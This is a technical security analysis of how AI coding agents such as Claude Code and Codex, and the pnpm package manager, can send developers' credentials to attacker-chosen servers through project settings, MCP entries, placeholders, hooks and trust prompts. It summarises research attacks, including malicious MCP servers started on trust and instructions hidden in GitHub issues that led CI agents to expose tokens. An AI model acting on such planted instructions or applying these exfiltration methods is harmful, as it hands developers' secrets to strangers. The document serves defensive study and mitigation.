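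In a trusted project, Codex loads the files but ignores ten settings. It prints a warning at startup if it finds any of them.

| Setting | What it controls | Likely risk if a stranger sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `openai_base_url` | Address of the built-in OpenAI provider | The stranger receives the OpenAI credential |
| `chatgpt_base_url` | Address used for ChatGPT's servers | The stranger receives a ChatGPT sign-in token |
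| `experimental_realtime_ws_base_url` | Address for realtime connections | The stranger receives the credential sent there |
| `model_providers` | Provider entries, each with an address and a key | The stranger pairs the developer's key with their own server |
| `model_provider` | Which provider entry Codex uses | Codex switches to an entry the developer didn't choose |
| `otel` | Export of activity records to a monitoring server | The stranger receives the records and any secret in the headers |
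| `notify` | Command that Codex runs for notifications | The stranger's command runs on the developer's machine |
| `profile` and `profiles` | Named sets of settings | A profile brings in settings that the list blocks |
| `apps_mcp_product_sku` | Product label attached to app requests | Requests carry a false label |

The last column is inferred from what each setting does, because OpenAI describes the risks only in general terms. According to its documentation, the rule is meant to keep project files from redirecting credentials, changing how Codex authenticates to a provider, or running notification and telemetry commands on the developer's machine.

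Codex CLI 0.129.0 introduced the rule on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the code change as "fix: ignore dangerous project-level config keys". Before that, an edition of OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* required only that the developer trust the project for its configuration file to apply. A trusted project could presumably redirect Codex's requests then, as it still could in Claude Code. An early version of OpenAI's list had nine settings and did not include `apps_mcp_product_sku`.

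The changelog doesn't mention an incident that prompted the rule, but researchers had found several ways to misuse Codex through a project's files. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that a project could put a command in `notify`, which Codex ran with the user's full privileges after the agent finished a turn. Check Point Research had found an earlier flaw that let a project's MCP entries run commands without approval. Anyone who could get a change into the repository could use this flaw to leave a backdoor for every developer who ran Codex there. Neither flaw involved a base URL, unlike the Claude Code flaw, which had been public since January.

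### What a project can do once Claude Code trusts it

In July 2026, Backslash Security tested whether Claude Code still uses a base URL set only in a project's settings file. The researchers put their server's URL in the `env` block of `.claude/settings.json`, made sure that no environment variable set a base URL, and opened an interactive session in a folder that Claude Code already trusted. Three model requests reached the server with the sign-in token attached.

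As a control, they moved the address from the file to the environment, with a second server listening. Claude Code sent identical requests to that server, so the session was working normally in both runs.

The researchers also looked at how Claude Code remembers trust. It keeps a flag for each folder path in `~/.claude.json`, a file in the developer's home directory. This has two consequences:

- Claude Code treats a folder as trusted if any folder above it is trusted. The home directory was trusted on the researchers' machine, so a project cloned anywhere beneath it opened without a prompt. According to Backslash Security, Anthropic's own issue tracker documents this inheritance.
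- The flag records nothing about what the project's settings contained when the developer accepted them. Claude Code has nothing to compare a later version with, so an edited settings file raises no new question.

In headless mode, Claude Code showed no prompt. The researchers ran it in an isolated container, in a folder it had never run in, with the address set only in the project's file, and it sent the credential to that address. They first saw this in version 2.1.7 and confirmed it in 2.1.220. Both are later than 2.0.65, the version that was supposed to make Claude Code prompt the user first.

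Suppose a developer trusts a harmless project in June. In July a contributor proposes a change that adds an `env` block with a new base URL, and a maintainer merges it. The developer downloads the update with `git pull` and asks Claude Code an ordinary question. Claude Code then sends the question, the token and some of the project's code to the contributor's server. Backslash Security considers this more realistic than an attack on someone opening the project for the first time.

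A developer who starts Claude Code in their home directory to ask a quick question has to accept the trust prompt, because declining it exits the program. Every project they later clone there inherits that acceptance, so accepting once may trust far more than they intended.

The researchers saw Claude Code forward a credential to a custom address in all six builds they sampled, but they report the interactive test of the project's file only for 2.1.220. They base their conclusion about edited files on the trust record and on reopening a trusted folder, and don't describe a test with a changed file. They didn't measure how long either kind of credential lasts, and they describe no attack on real users.

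### What four tools ask

In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI published research called TrustFall, which compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes the results:

| Tool | What the prompt tells the developer |
|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1 and later | Asks whether the developer created the project or trusts it |
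| Gemini CLI (Google) | Lists the project's MCP servers by name |
| Cursor CLI | Mentions MCP in general terms |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | Asks a general trust question, with no mention of MCP |

In all four, "yes" is the default, so pressing Enter accepts.

Adversa AI's attack needed two small files in the project. One defined an MCP server that was a malicious program, and the other approved it in advance. When the developer accepted the trust prompt, the program started with the developer's permissions, before the model had done anything. It could read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects. In 2025 Anthropic had stopped projects from approving their own MCP servers before the developer answered the prompt, but TrustFall showed that a project could still do so once the developer accepted.

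Claude Code's trust prompt has become less specific. An earlier version, probably the one Donenfeld and Vanunu had praised, warned that the project could run code through MCP. It also let the developer trust the folder with MCP turned off. Anthropic later removed that option, and the prompt became a "quick safety check" on whether the developer trusts the project.

Gemini CLI's list gives a careful reader the most information. But whoever writes the project also names the server, and can give a malicious one an ordinary name such as "linter". A base URL is easier to judge, because a developer who expects requests to go to Anthropic can recognize an unfamiliar host. Backslash Security notes that Claude Code prompts the user only about the folder.

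TrustFall tested MCP servers, not provider addresses, so it doesn't show whether the other three tools would send a provider key to an address chosen by the project. Backslash Security says Cursor has a similar gap through `.vscode/settings.json`, an editor settings file that many projects include, but gives no further detail.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic accepted neither report as a vulnerability. It declined TrustFall because it considers a developer who accepts the prompt to have consented to everything in the project, including its MCP servers. It rated Backslash Security's report "Informative", a label that usually means a report needs no fix. For addresses set in the developer's own terminal, it reasoned that a command-line tool is supposed to read its environment and that someone who can set a variable in the developer's shell already controls the machine.

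Backslash Security agrees about the shell, which seems right because an attacker who can edit a developer's shell profile can replace the `claude` command itself.

The argument about trusted folders is stronger than Anthropic's brief answer suggests. A trusted project can already define hooks, and a hook can read the developer's key from the disk and send it anywhere. If Claude Code refused the project's base URL, an attacker could write a hook instead. Many developers also ask the agent to run a project's tests, which are code that the project's authors wrote. On this view, refusing one setting would give developers false confidence without limiting what an attacker could do.

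A list of forbidden settings can also be incomplete. LiteLLM had to fix a similar check three times, and OpenAI has already had to add to its own list. The rule "only trust projects whose code you would run" is at least easy for a developer to remember.

#### When a project changes after the developer trusts it

Anthropic's argument holds fairly well here. When developers pull an update and run the tests, they execute whatever the update contains, with or without an agent. If a hostile contributor got a change merged, the project's review failed, and Claude Code can't fix that.

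A base URL is easier to get through review than a hook because it looks like routine configuration rather than a command, and Anthropic recommended the `env` block as a way to give a whole team the same variables. Security software may also notice a theft by command, because a new program reads a credentials file and opens a connection. With a changed base URL, Claude Code makes the connection itself, as it does in normal use. The attacker gains no new power from the setting but is less likely to be caught. Backslash Security advises teams to review `.claude/settings.json` as carefully as executable code, which is sensible given how Claude Code treats the file.

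#### When the developer never saw a prompt

Trust inherited from a parent folder is harder to defend because the argument relies on consent. A developer who once accepted the prompt for their home directory was never asked about a project they cloned there a year later. Developers often keep unfamiliar code in their home directories, and the prompt doesn't mention future contents, so it would be a weak reply for Anthropic to say that the developer trusted everything in the folder.

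#### When nobody is present

In headless mode, nobody consents to anything. The best defence of this is that whoever wrote the CI job decided to run an agent on the code. That argument is reasonable if the job runs only on changes a maintainer has already merged.

It's much weaker for an agent that reviews pull requests from outsiders, which is a natural use for one. CI services normally give untrusted builds no secrets, but an agent needs a provider credential to call the model. The maintainers therefore have to make an exception, and the outsider's version of the settings file can then determine where that credential is sent.

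Adversa AI demonstrated the MCP version of this attack on Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in headless mode. A pull request supplied the project file, which started a program that sent the runner's environment variables to an outside server. Help Net Security lists deploy keys, signing certificates and cloud tokens among the secrets such a program could reach.

For CI, Backslash Security recommends the automation token, `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN`, instead of a developer's sign-in. Anthropic's server rejected that token when the researchers tried it on the part of the API that manages account keys. A thief can still use it to make model requests at the owner's expense. Restricting which hosts a CI machine may contact also helps, unless the attacker can receive requests through a permitted host.

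Adversa AI accepts Anthropic's boundary in principle but objects that the prompt doesn't tell developers enough about what they are agreeing to. That criticism is fair, but a clearer prompt wouldn't help with inherited trust or headless mode, where developers don't see a prompt.

### Asking about the destination instead

Backslash Security proposes that Claude Code show a consent prompt naming the destination address whenever it is about to send a credential anywhere other than the default address. In interactive sessions, Claude Code already shows a similar prompt before it uses an API key found in the environment.

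The researchers also describe how to test such a fix from outside. The tester points the base URL at a server they control and runs an ordinary command. A prompt should name the destination before any credential reaches the server, and if the tester declines, the server should receive no `Authorization` header.

Asking on every request would be too disruptive for people who use a gateway. Claude Code could instead ask once for each address and remember the answer. This would amount to host binding, because each approval would cover the credential for one host only. Claude Code would ask again if the project's file later changed to a new address, and it would also ask about an unapproved address in a project that had inherited its trust from a parent folder.

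Headless mode would still need a different rule because there is no user to ask. The safe choice is to accept addresses only from the command line, the environment or the user's own settings, and not from the project. Codex does something close to this.

### What the Codex rule stops and what it leaves open

The table shows whether each agent sends the provider credential to a base URL that appears only in a project's file. The entries for Claude Code come from Backslash Security's findings, and the entries for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation.

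| Situation | Claude Code 2.1.220 | Codex 0.129.0 and later |
|---|---|---|
| The developer declines to trust the project | No | No |
| The developer trusts the project | Yes | No |
| A parent folder is already trusted | Yes, without a prompt | No |
| The address appears after the developer has trusted the project | Yes, without a new prompt | No |
| Headless mode | Yes, without a prompt | No |

The result for Codex is the same in every row because its rule doesn't depend on what the user was asked. This is the rule's main advantage over a trust prompt.

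However, the list covers only ten settings and omits hooks and MCP servers, which OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* also describes. *Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes research by the monitoring company Datadog with the rule that trusting a project in Codex means letting it execute code. As soon as Codex loads a trusted project, it starts any local MCP server that the project defines, before it reads the project's written instructions and before the developer has typed anything.

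A project's author also writes the whole MCP entry, including which server to use and which environment variables Codex passes to it. Under the documented rules, a trusted project could apparently make Codex pass the developer's provider key to a stranger's MCP server, even though it can't redirect the key through `model_providers`.

Codex can also apply a developer's earlier trust in a project to files added later. PromptArmor, a security company, describes a developer who clones a safe project, trusts it and later pulls a malicious `config.toml`. In the company's demonstration, a command in such a file installed a malicious npm package. The package searched the user's desktop, downloads and home folders for a planted file of fake credentials and sent it to the researchers' server.

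Blocking a base URL still seems worthwhile, although Anthropic is right that it doesn't make a hostile project safe to trust. It prevents the theft that is hardest to notice, and an attacker who has to run a program instead leaves more evidence for a reviewer or a security tool to find.

With a list of blocked settings, OpenAI has to think of every dangerous one, including those that later versions add. It could instead let project files change only settings known to be harmless. Or it could bind the provider key to its host, so that a setting missing from the list could still redirect the request, but the key would not go with it. Codex already restricts one use of API keys in a similar way. Since version 0.136.0, released on 1 June 2026, a developer can use an API key to register a machine for remote execution, but only with approved OpenAI hosts.

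### The cost to teams that share a gateway

Unlike a Claude Code team, a team that uses Codex can't share its gateway's address by committing it to the project. It has several other places to put it:

- Each developer can add the gateway to `~/.codex/config.toml`.
- An administrator can install a system-wide file, `/etc/codex/config.toml`, through the software that manages the company's machines. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Configuration Hierarchy*, describes this arrangement.
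- A CI job can set the address on the command line with `--config`.

A developer who works for several clients, each with its own gateway, can use profiles. A profile is a separate file in the developer's own `.codex` folder, and it needs to contain only the settings that differ from the usual ones:

```toml
# ~/.codex/client-a.config.toml
model_provider = "client-a"

[model_providers.client-a]
name = "Client A gateway"
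base_url = "https://gateway-a.example/v1"
env_key = "CLIENT_A_KEY"
```

The developer starts Codex with `codex --profile client-a`. The project can't select the profile, since `profile` is one of the ignored settings. If the developer forgets the option, Codex uses their default provider and sends the client's code to a company that the client may not have approved. This risk falls on the people the gateway was meant to protect. Leaving the gateway's address in the project's file reduces the risk a little, because Codex then warns at startup that it has ignored the setting.

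For most teams the extra work is small. A new employee usually has to get a credential for the gateway anyway, and nobody should commit that credential to the project. Adding the gateway's address at the same time takes a few more lines. If the gateway moves, a company with managed machines can update one file centrally, while a small team has to ask everyone to edit their own copy.

Claude Code administrators have a comparable option in managed settings, which can also turn off automatic approval of a project's MCP servers on every machine. Rony Utevsky, who led the TrustFall research, confirmed to Help Net Security that no other settings can override managed ones. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said his company hadn't often seen organizations use managed settings securely. The Codex design has an advantage here because a default protects more people than a setting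 someone has to turn on. That summer, pnpm similarly limited how project files could use environment variables.

### How often projects contain such settings

A ban on project base URLs would be easier to judge if someone had counted the projects that set one. The nearest measurement is in *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories containing files for coding agents. It classed 2,660 as setups, meaning projects that combine at least two kinds of agent file, such as MCP entries and hooks. The rest were collections of reusable instructions.

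Two of their checks come close to the subject:

- The scanner raised five warnings about the endpoint of an MCP server, meaning the address where the agent reaches it. A review that used a language model kept one of them.
- Another check looked for projects in which one component reads a credential and a connected one sends data over the network. It flagged six projects, and none turned out to be a theft. In five, the project used a key with the service that had issued it. In the other, the scanner had mistaken code that counts tokens, the units of text that a model processes, for code that reads a credential.

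These small numbers don't show that hostile addresses are rare. Kapner and colleagues didn't measure how many problems their scanner missed, and they report no count of base URLs. They found their projects mainly through lists, labels and marketplaces for agent tools, where an attacker's project may not appear. They also dropped 1,322 candidates that had only one kind of component and fewer than five skills, probably including any project whose only agent file was a settings file with a stranger's address. The teams most likely to set a gateway address work in private repositories, which the study didn't cover.

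The study's clearest result is that 260 of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration (24.5%) named an MCP package without pinning its version. The publisher of such a package can change what a trusted project runs on the developer's machine without any change to the project itself. Asking the developer to trust the project again whenever a settings file changes would help with a new base URL, but it wouldn't detect a changed package. The remedy is to pin the version, as with actions in CI.

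### Claude Code's exception for one setting

Kapner and colleagues also note that a project's settings can no longer turn on Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. The change took effect in version 2.1.257, and Anthropic's documentation described it by late September 2026.

This doesn't fit well with the position that trusting a folder means accepting everything in it, since that would include that setting. Anthropic evidently decided that some choices belong to the developer even in a trusted folder, which is also the reasoning behind Codex's list.

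Anthropic hasn't documented the same exception for the base URL. Its documentation still says a project's `env` block can set one after the trust prompt. Backslash Security's tests ended with version 2.1.220 in July, so they wouldn't show a later change. If Anthropic extended the exception to the base URL, teams that had followed its advice to share variables through the project would have to move their gateway's address to managed or user-level settings.

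## June to September 2026: Environment variables inside repository files

Host binding protects a token when the developer's own settings contain both the token and its host, but not when a project's file can supply both. An attacker doesn't know the developer's token, but can put a placeholder such as `${NPM_TOKEN}` in the file, and the tool replaces the placeholder with the real value on the developer's machine.

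Some projects commit a line like this to `.npmrc` for a good reason:

```
//registry.npmjs.org/:_authToken=${NPM_TOKEN}
```

Each developer or CI job supplies a token through the environment, so the file contains no secret and the team can publish it. The line also names the credential's registry, as npm requires.

A hostile project can use the same form but name the attacker's server as the registry. The package manager then sends the credential because its prefix matches the server's address. They match because the attacker wrote both. Kochan's fix for unscoped tokens in pnpm doesn't help, because it ties a token to the registry named in the same file, which here is the attacker's.

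A placeholder can name any variable in the package manager's environment, not just one that holds an npm token. If a coding agent has `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` in its environment and runs `pnpm install`, pnpm may inherit the key.

### How pnpm sent secrets before any script ran

Until June 2026, pnpm expanded placeholders in two files that come with a project. One was `.npmrc`, and the other was `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, which holds settings for a repository that contains several packages. Kochan, in *Why pnpm no longer expands environment variables in a repository's .npmrc*, explains how a hostile project could use this to collect secrets. With the code path from Corgea's *pnpm*, a copy of the security advisory, the leak went like this:

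1. A developer or a CI job ran `pnpm install` in the project.
2. pnpm read the project's settings and replaced the placeholders with values from the environment.
3. It added the results to the registry addresses and credentials it was going to use.
4. It asked the registry which versions of each package existed, a step called dependency resolution. The request went to the attacker's server with the secret in the web address or in the `Authorization` header.
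5. Only after this would pnpm have run any install scripts.

Blocking install scripts is a common defence against hostile packages, and pnpm has protections of that kind. They made no difference here because the secret had left the victim's machine by step 4, and the attacker didn't need to run any code there.

The flaw's public record, CVE-2026-55180, appeared on 25 June 2026, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55180* (2026). The flaw affected every pnpm version before 10.34.2 and versions 11.0.0 to 11.5.2. It also affected pacquet, a Rust version of pnpm maintained by the same developers. Snyk's *Insufficiently Protected Credentials Affecting pnpm package* (2026) credits the report to a user called mldangelo-oai. The maintainers fixed the flaw as part of a batch of 20 suspected flaws.

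GitLab's *CVE-2026-55180* (2026) gives the severity as 6.5 out of 10. An early assessment scored it 8.8, assuming that an attacker could run code. The advisory text that Corgea copied corrects this to 7.4 because the flaw only disclosed secrets. The difference between 7.4 and 6.5 depends on whether the harm spreads beyond pnpm. It usually would, since a stolen CI token is useful for getting into other systems, so 7.4 seems the better figure.

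### What pnpm stopped expanding

Versions 10.34.2 and 11.5.3 ignore a placeholder if it appears in one of these settings in a project's files:

| File | Settings |
|---|---|
| `.npmrc` | Registry addresses (`registry`, and `@scope:registry` for one group of packages) |
| `.npmrc` | Proxy addresses |
| `.npmrc` | Any key that begins with a registry's address (`//host/…`) |
| `.npmrc` | Credentials: `_authToken`, `_auth`, `_password`, `username`, `tokenHelper`, `cert` and `key` |
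| `pnpm-workspace.yaml` | Registry addresses (`registry`, `registries`, `namedRegistries`) |

A project can still write a registry's address in full. pnpm discards only the settings that contain a placeholder, and it prints a warning that explains how to move them.

In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-2phv-j68v-wwqx* (2026) reported an earlier problem with `tokenHelper`, a pnpm setting that holds the path of a program that prints a token. pnpm substituted the values of environment variables into the setting, so an attacker who controlled a build's environment variables could run commands through the victim's settings file.

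pnpm still expands placeholders in settings that don't come from the repository:

- the developer's own `~/.npmrc`, or another file that the developer chooses with the `npmrcAuthFile` setting
- the global configuration
- command-line options
- settings supplied through environment variables

A team with the `${NPM_TOKEN}` line in its project file can therefore move it to each developer's home directory. It can also run `pnpm config set`, which writes to the user's configuration and never to the project's file.

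Since version 11.6, a CI job can do without a file altogether:

```
env "pnpm_config_//registry.npmjs.org/:_authToken=$NPM_TOKEN" pnpm install
```

Here the variable's name includes the registry, and pnpm sends the token only to that registry. A hostile project can choose another registry but can't rename the variable, so it can't redirect the token. The name `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` doesn't include a host, so it doesn't restrict where the key is sent.

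Shells don't accept slashes and colons in the name of an exported variable, so the example needs the `env` program. pnpm's *Authentication Settings* describes a newer variable, `pnpm_config__auth`, with an ordinary name and a value that pairs each registry with its token. Its entries also override the project's choice of registry, so a company can make every CI job use the company's registry.

### A breaking change in a patch release

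Software projects commonly use patch releases for fixes that shouldn't break anything and save changes that break existing setups for a new major version. Under that convention, a change that stops committed `${NPM_TOKEN}` lines from working belonged in pnpm 12. Kochan shipped it in patch releases of versions 10 and 11, and it disrupted some CI pipelines.

He apologised for the disruption but defended the decision. The report came with a working exploit, and he said waiting for the next major version would have meant "knowingly shipping a way for any repository to read your secrets". People still on version 10 would have received the fix only through a patch release.

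This was the right choice because a developer whose install fails for lack of a token finds out at once and can fix the settings in a few minutes, while one whose token has leaked may never find out. Many users also had nothing to change. On GitHub Actions, the standard action for installing Node.js can write the token's settings to a user-level file, where pnpm still expands environment variables.

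For CI systems with too many pipelines to edit, pnpm lets an administrator restore the old behaviour by setting the environment variable `PNPM_CONFIG_NPMRC_AUTH_FILE=.npmrc`. This makes pnpm treat the project's file as if it were the user's own. A repository can't set the variable itself, but setting it removes the protection completely and also lets the project's file run a program through `tokenHelper`. Kochan advises using it only where every repository is trusted. A company that set it for all its CI jobs, including those that build outsiders' pull requests, would reopen the leak.

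If a project's registry address contained a placeholder, pnpm used to ignore the address and request the packages from a different registry. This could be dangerous for a company's private packages, because a stranger might have published a package with the same name on the public registry. Since version 11.28.12, pnpm has stopped with an error instead.

### The settings that the list missed

A project's `.npmrc` could get around the June fix by changing which files pnpm trusted. The settings `userconfig`, `globalconfig` and `prefix` set where pnpm looks for the user's and the machine's configuration. A hostile project could point them at another file in the same repository, and pnpm would load that file as trusted, expand its placeholders and accept a `tokenHelper` from it. pnpm fixed this in version 10.34.3 by locating the trusted files before it reads anything from the project.

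The next gap was in the proxy settings. Inedo reproduces the advisory, GHSA-vx52-2968-3vc6, which the maintainers published on 1 September 2026. pnpm read `.npmrc` and `pnpm-workspace.yaml` with separate code, each with its own list of protected settings, and only the `.npmrc` list included proxy addresses. A project could put a placeholder in a proxy address in `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, and pnpm would fill in the secret while it was still loading its settings.

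The secret was part of the proxy's own address, so the attacker could get it even though an ordinary proxy can't read HTTPS traffic. If the secret was in the host name, the DNS lookup alone would have sent it to the attacker.

| | CVE-2026-55180 | GHSA-vx52-2968-3vc6 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the placeholder was | Registry addresses and credentials | Proxy addresses |
| File | `.npmrc` and `pnpm-workspace.yaml` | `pnpm-workspace.yaml` |
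| How the secret left | In a request to the registry | In the proxy's address |
| Fixed in | 10.34.2 and 11.5.3 | 10.34.5 and 11.11.0 |
| Rust version affected | Yes | No |

A developer who installed 10.34.2 to fix the first flaw and then stopped updating was still exposed to the second, which had existed since version 10.7.0 introduced placeholders in setting names and values. The fix for the second flaw added five names to the list: `httpProxy`, `httpsProxy`, `noProxy`, `proxy` and `noproxy`.

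The advisory did not settle whether pnpm should keep a token when a registry redirects a request from HTTPS to HTTP. Version 12.23.0, released later, was the first to send registry credentials only over HTTPS.

### A list of settings or a rule for the whole file

pnpm could have refused to expand any placeholder in a file that comes with the repository. That rule would have prevented the September leak, because nobody would have had to remember the proxy settings. It would also cover settings that later versions add.

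A blanket rule would also break harmless placeholders, such as one for a folder path that begins with the developer's home directory. A patch release that had already broken some pipelines would have broken more. The rule wouldn't have stopped the `userconfig` bypass, in which pnpm treated a file from the repository as the user's own, because any rule about repository files depends on identifying them correctly.

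A better compromise would be to list the settings in which a project may use placeholders, such as folder paths, and expand placeholders nowhere else. If the maintainers left out a harmless setting, somebody's path would stop working and they would report it. With a list of forbidden settings, nobody notices that a dangerous one is missing until a researcher or a thief finds it. pnpm's list has kept growing, and now includes the paths of certificate files.

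Removing placeholders could make things worse, because people might write the key itself into the file. In *Is there a way to retrieve secrets*, a question on a Google developer forum, Adrian says he had been supplying secrets to Gemini CLI through variables. This didn't seem to work in Antigravity, another Google coding tool, and he didn't want to save the raw values in its configuration file. A less careful user might have saved them there and then committed the file.

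#### npm, Yarn and Bun

The two advisories cover only pnpm and its related packages, but other JavaScript package managers have similar features. As of 2025, npm allowed environment variables in any `.npmrc` file, including a project's, according to its documentation. Yarn allowed them in `.yarnrc.yml`, which usually sits in the project folder, and Bun allowed them in both `bunfig.toml` and `.npmrc`.

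npm's ban on unscoped tokens doesn't address this, because a scoped line can contain a placeholder. Unless the package manager has a rule like pnpm's, the safest way to install an unfamiliar project's packages is from a terminal with no secrets in its environment.

### Placeholders in a project's MCP file

Claude Code has the same feature for MCP servers. A team can commit a file called `.mcp.json`, which lists the servers that everyone on the project should use. This harmless entry connects to an issue tracker:

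```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://tracker.example/mcp",
      "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer ${TRACKER_TOKEN}" }
    }
  }
}
```

Whoever writes the file chooses the host and the name of the secret in the entry. Claude Code expands placeholders in the address and headers of a remote server, and in the command, arguments and environment of a local server.

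An edition of Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* that covers version 2.1.246 describes this expansion with no exceptions for particular variables. By version 2.1.299, the documentation said that Claude Code treats certain credential variables as empty in a remote server's address and headers. These include its own keys, such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`, cloud provider credentials, and others such as `NPM_TOKEN`. Anthropic's stated reason is that a project's file or a plugin shouldn't be able to send these credentials to a server it names.

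If an entry references one of them, the server receives the word `Bearer` with nothing after it and normally rejects the request. Claude Code reports a failed connection and mentions the real cause only in its debug log, so a developer with a legitimate configuration may take some time to work out why it stopped working. pnpm's warning is better because it includes instructions for fixing the problem.

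This is a list of forbidden names, so it has the same weakness as pnpm's list of forbidden settings. Anthropic's example of a name that still expands is `API_KEY`, which would be one of an attacker's first guesses. Developers who need to send a listed credential to an MCP server can copy it into a variable with a different name. Any project's file can then use the copy if the file's author guesses the new name.

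#### Why the header command has a stricter rule

An entry can also use `headersHelper` to specify a command that prints the headers for Claude Code to send. If the command comes from a project's `.mcp.json`, Claude Code runs it without environment variables whose names contain `TOKEN`, `SECRET`, `PASSWORD`, `KEY` or `AUTH`, except for some Git variables. This removes both `API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`.

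The same pattern would make placeholders in headers nearly useless, since they mainly exist to supply a token for the server. A command can get a token in other ways, such as by reading a file or a password store, so the rule stops a command from picking up secrets through the environment but doesn't stop a hostile one from reading them off the disk.

Anthropic has dealt with that separately. Since version 2.1.238, the command runs only if the developer has accepted the trust prompt for the project's own folder. Trust in a parent folder doesn't count, and the rule also applies in headless mode. If nobody has trusted the folder, Claude Code connects without running the command and prints a message explaining this. For this setting, Anthropic has closed the two gaps that Backslash Security found with a project's base URL.

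In headless mode, Claude Code still loads a project's MCP servers without asking for approval. A CI job that runs it on an outsider's pull request could send the outsider's server any variable that the list of credentials doesn't cover. Starting Claude Code with `--strict-mcp-config` prevents this by limiting it to the servers named on the command line.

#### Other agents

In Codex, a trusted project's MCP entry can name the variable that holds a secret, so it doesn't need a placeholder.

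Cursor uses the form `${env:NAME}`. A forum user reported in *Config interpolation ${env:NAME} not working in headers for remote MCP servers* that Cursor sent remote servers the placeholder instead of the value, although expansion in headers was documented. Expansion worked for local servers. While the bug lasted, a hostile project couldn't have collected a secret through these headers, but fixing it without adding a rule about credentials would have removed that protection.

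### HTTP hooks and their lists of permitted variables

A hook in Claude Code doesn't have to be a command. It can also be a web request that Claude Code sends when something happens in a session, for example just before the agent runs a command. A company might use one to have its own server check each command. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example like this, in which the request authenticates with a token from the environment:

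```json
{
  "type": "http",
  "url": "http://localhost:8080/hooks/pre-tool-use",
  "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer $MY_TOKEN" },
  "allowedEnvVars": ["MY_TOKEN"]
}
```

Claude Code fills in a variable only if `allowedEnvVars` lists it, and replaces any other with an empty string. Without the list, it fills in no variables. In MCP headers, by contrast, it fills in every variable except known credentials.

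The hook itself contains the list of permitted variables, which weakens what is normally the stronger design. Hooks can be in the shared `.claude/settings.json`, so whoever writes a hostile project can set the address, the header and the list. The list prevents accidents, such as a typo that puts the wrong variable in a header, but it doesn't protect a developer who trusts a hostile project.

Two other settings can restrict all HTTP hooks, whatever file they come from. `httpHookAllowedEnvVars` limits which variables Claude Code may put in the hooks' headers, and `allowedHttpHookUrls` limits which URLs the hooks may send requests to. Anthropic says the URL list is merged across settings levels, so a project may be able to add its own server. To prevent this, an administrator can use `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which blocks all project hooks.

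Even a perfect list of variables would cover only HTTP hooks, while a command hook runs with Claude Code's environment. The restriction therefore helps most where a company already blocks command hooks or reviews them carefully. It also applies only to the request's headers, so a hostile server would still receive the body, which contains details of the event such as the command the agent is about to run.

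GitHub's Copilot agent also supports HTTP hooks. When the agent runs in GitHub's cloud, a firewall restricts its outgoing connections, according to GitHub's *hooks reference*. A firewall can block a request to an unapproved host regardless of what the request's headers contain or which file defined it.

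## 2026: Requests the model writes itself, in shell commands and Git operations

Programmers at Anthropic and pnpm wrote the code that sent keys to the wrong servers, so they could stop those leaks by changing it. A coding agent also sends requests that nobody programmed in advance. When a task calls for one, the model writes a shell command and the agent runs it on the developer's machine:

```
curl --header "Authorization: Bearer $STATUS_KEY" https://api.example.com/v1/status
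```

The model writes the whole curl command, including the address, which it may have taken from a README, an issue in the project's tracker or a configuration file. The shell replaces `$STATUS_KEY` with the variable's value before starting curl, so the model can send a key it has never seen.

### Why host binding doesn't apply

Unlike npm's scoped tokens, an environment variable doesn't specify a host, so neither the shell nor curl can check the address against one. curl's redirect rule doesn't help either, since it treats the first host as the right one.

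Programs that manage their own credentials still protect them when the model writes the command. npm matches each token to its registry, and a Git credential helper that checks the host returns nothing for one it doesn't recognize. A command bypasses this protection when it contains the key itself or the variable that holds it.

An address in a README also goes through fewer checks than a base URL in a settings file. Codex's list of ignored settings doesn't cover it, because the agent reads the README as ordinary text. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers at Novee Security hid instructions in public issues that made agents in CI expose tokens, and that the vendors have since fixed the flaws.

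On a developer's machine, the remaining safeguard is the agent's permission system. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most shell commands. Its interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a separate model blocks actions it judges unsafe. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands in advance. UpGuard, a security company, found the rule `Bash(curl:*)`, which allows any curl command to any destination, in 21.3% of the settings files it examined.

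### A test script that reads its address from a file

Suppose that a project has a short script to check whether a payment service is working:

```
#!/bin/sh
# scripts/check-payments.sh
URL=$(cat config/payments-url.txt)
curl --header "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENTS_KEY" "$URL"
```

The text file contains one line, `https://api.example.com/v1/status`. The team keeps the address there so that it can switch between the test service and the live one without editing the script. A developer has a real `PAYMENTS_KEY` in the terminal and asks the agent to run the project's checks:

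1. The model reads the README, finds the script and proposes `sh scripts/check-payments.sh`.
2. The developer or the permission system approves the command.
3. The shell reads the address from the file.
4. The shell puts the key in the header.
5. curl sends the request.

If a contributor has changed the line in the text file to `https://elsewhere.example/v1/status`, the steps are the same and the contributor's server gets the key. The approval at step 2 is a weak check, because the command shows neither the address nor the key. The best place for a check is between steps 3 and 4, when the script has the address but hasn't yet attached the key. These lines, placed before the curl command, would do it:

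```
case "$URL" in
  https://api.example.com/*) ;;
  *) echo "Not sending the key to $URL" >&2; exit 1 ;;
esac
```

Without the slash after the host name, the pattern would also match longer host names that begin with `api.example.com`, and a stranger could register one.

Anyone who can edit the text file can usually edit the script too, so the check won't stop a determined attacker. It does help catch mistakes and changes that a reviewer might otherwise miss, since a deleted safety check looks more suspicious than a new address. To guard against a hostile project, the developer needs a precaution outside the project, such as giving the agent a key that works only on the test service.

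### AutoGPT's clone function

Some agents give the model ready-made functions that build the request from a few values the model supplies. The programmer can put a host check in the function. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a known flaw in version 0.4.2 of the open-source agent AutoGPT, where this check was missing.

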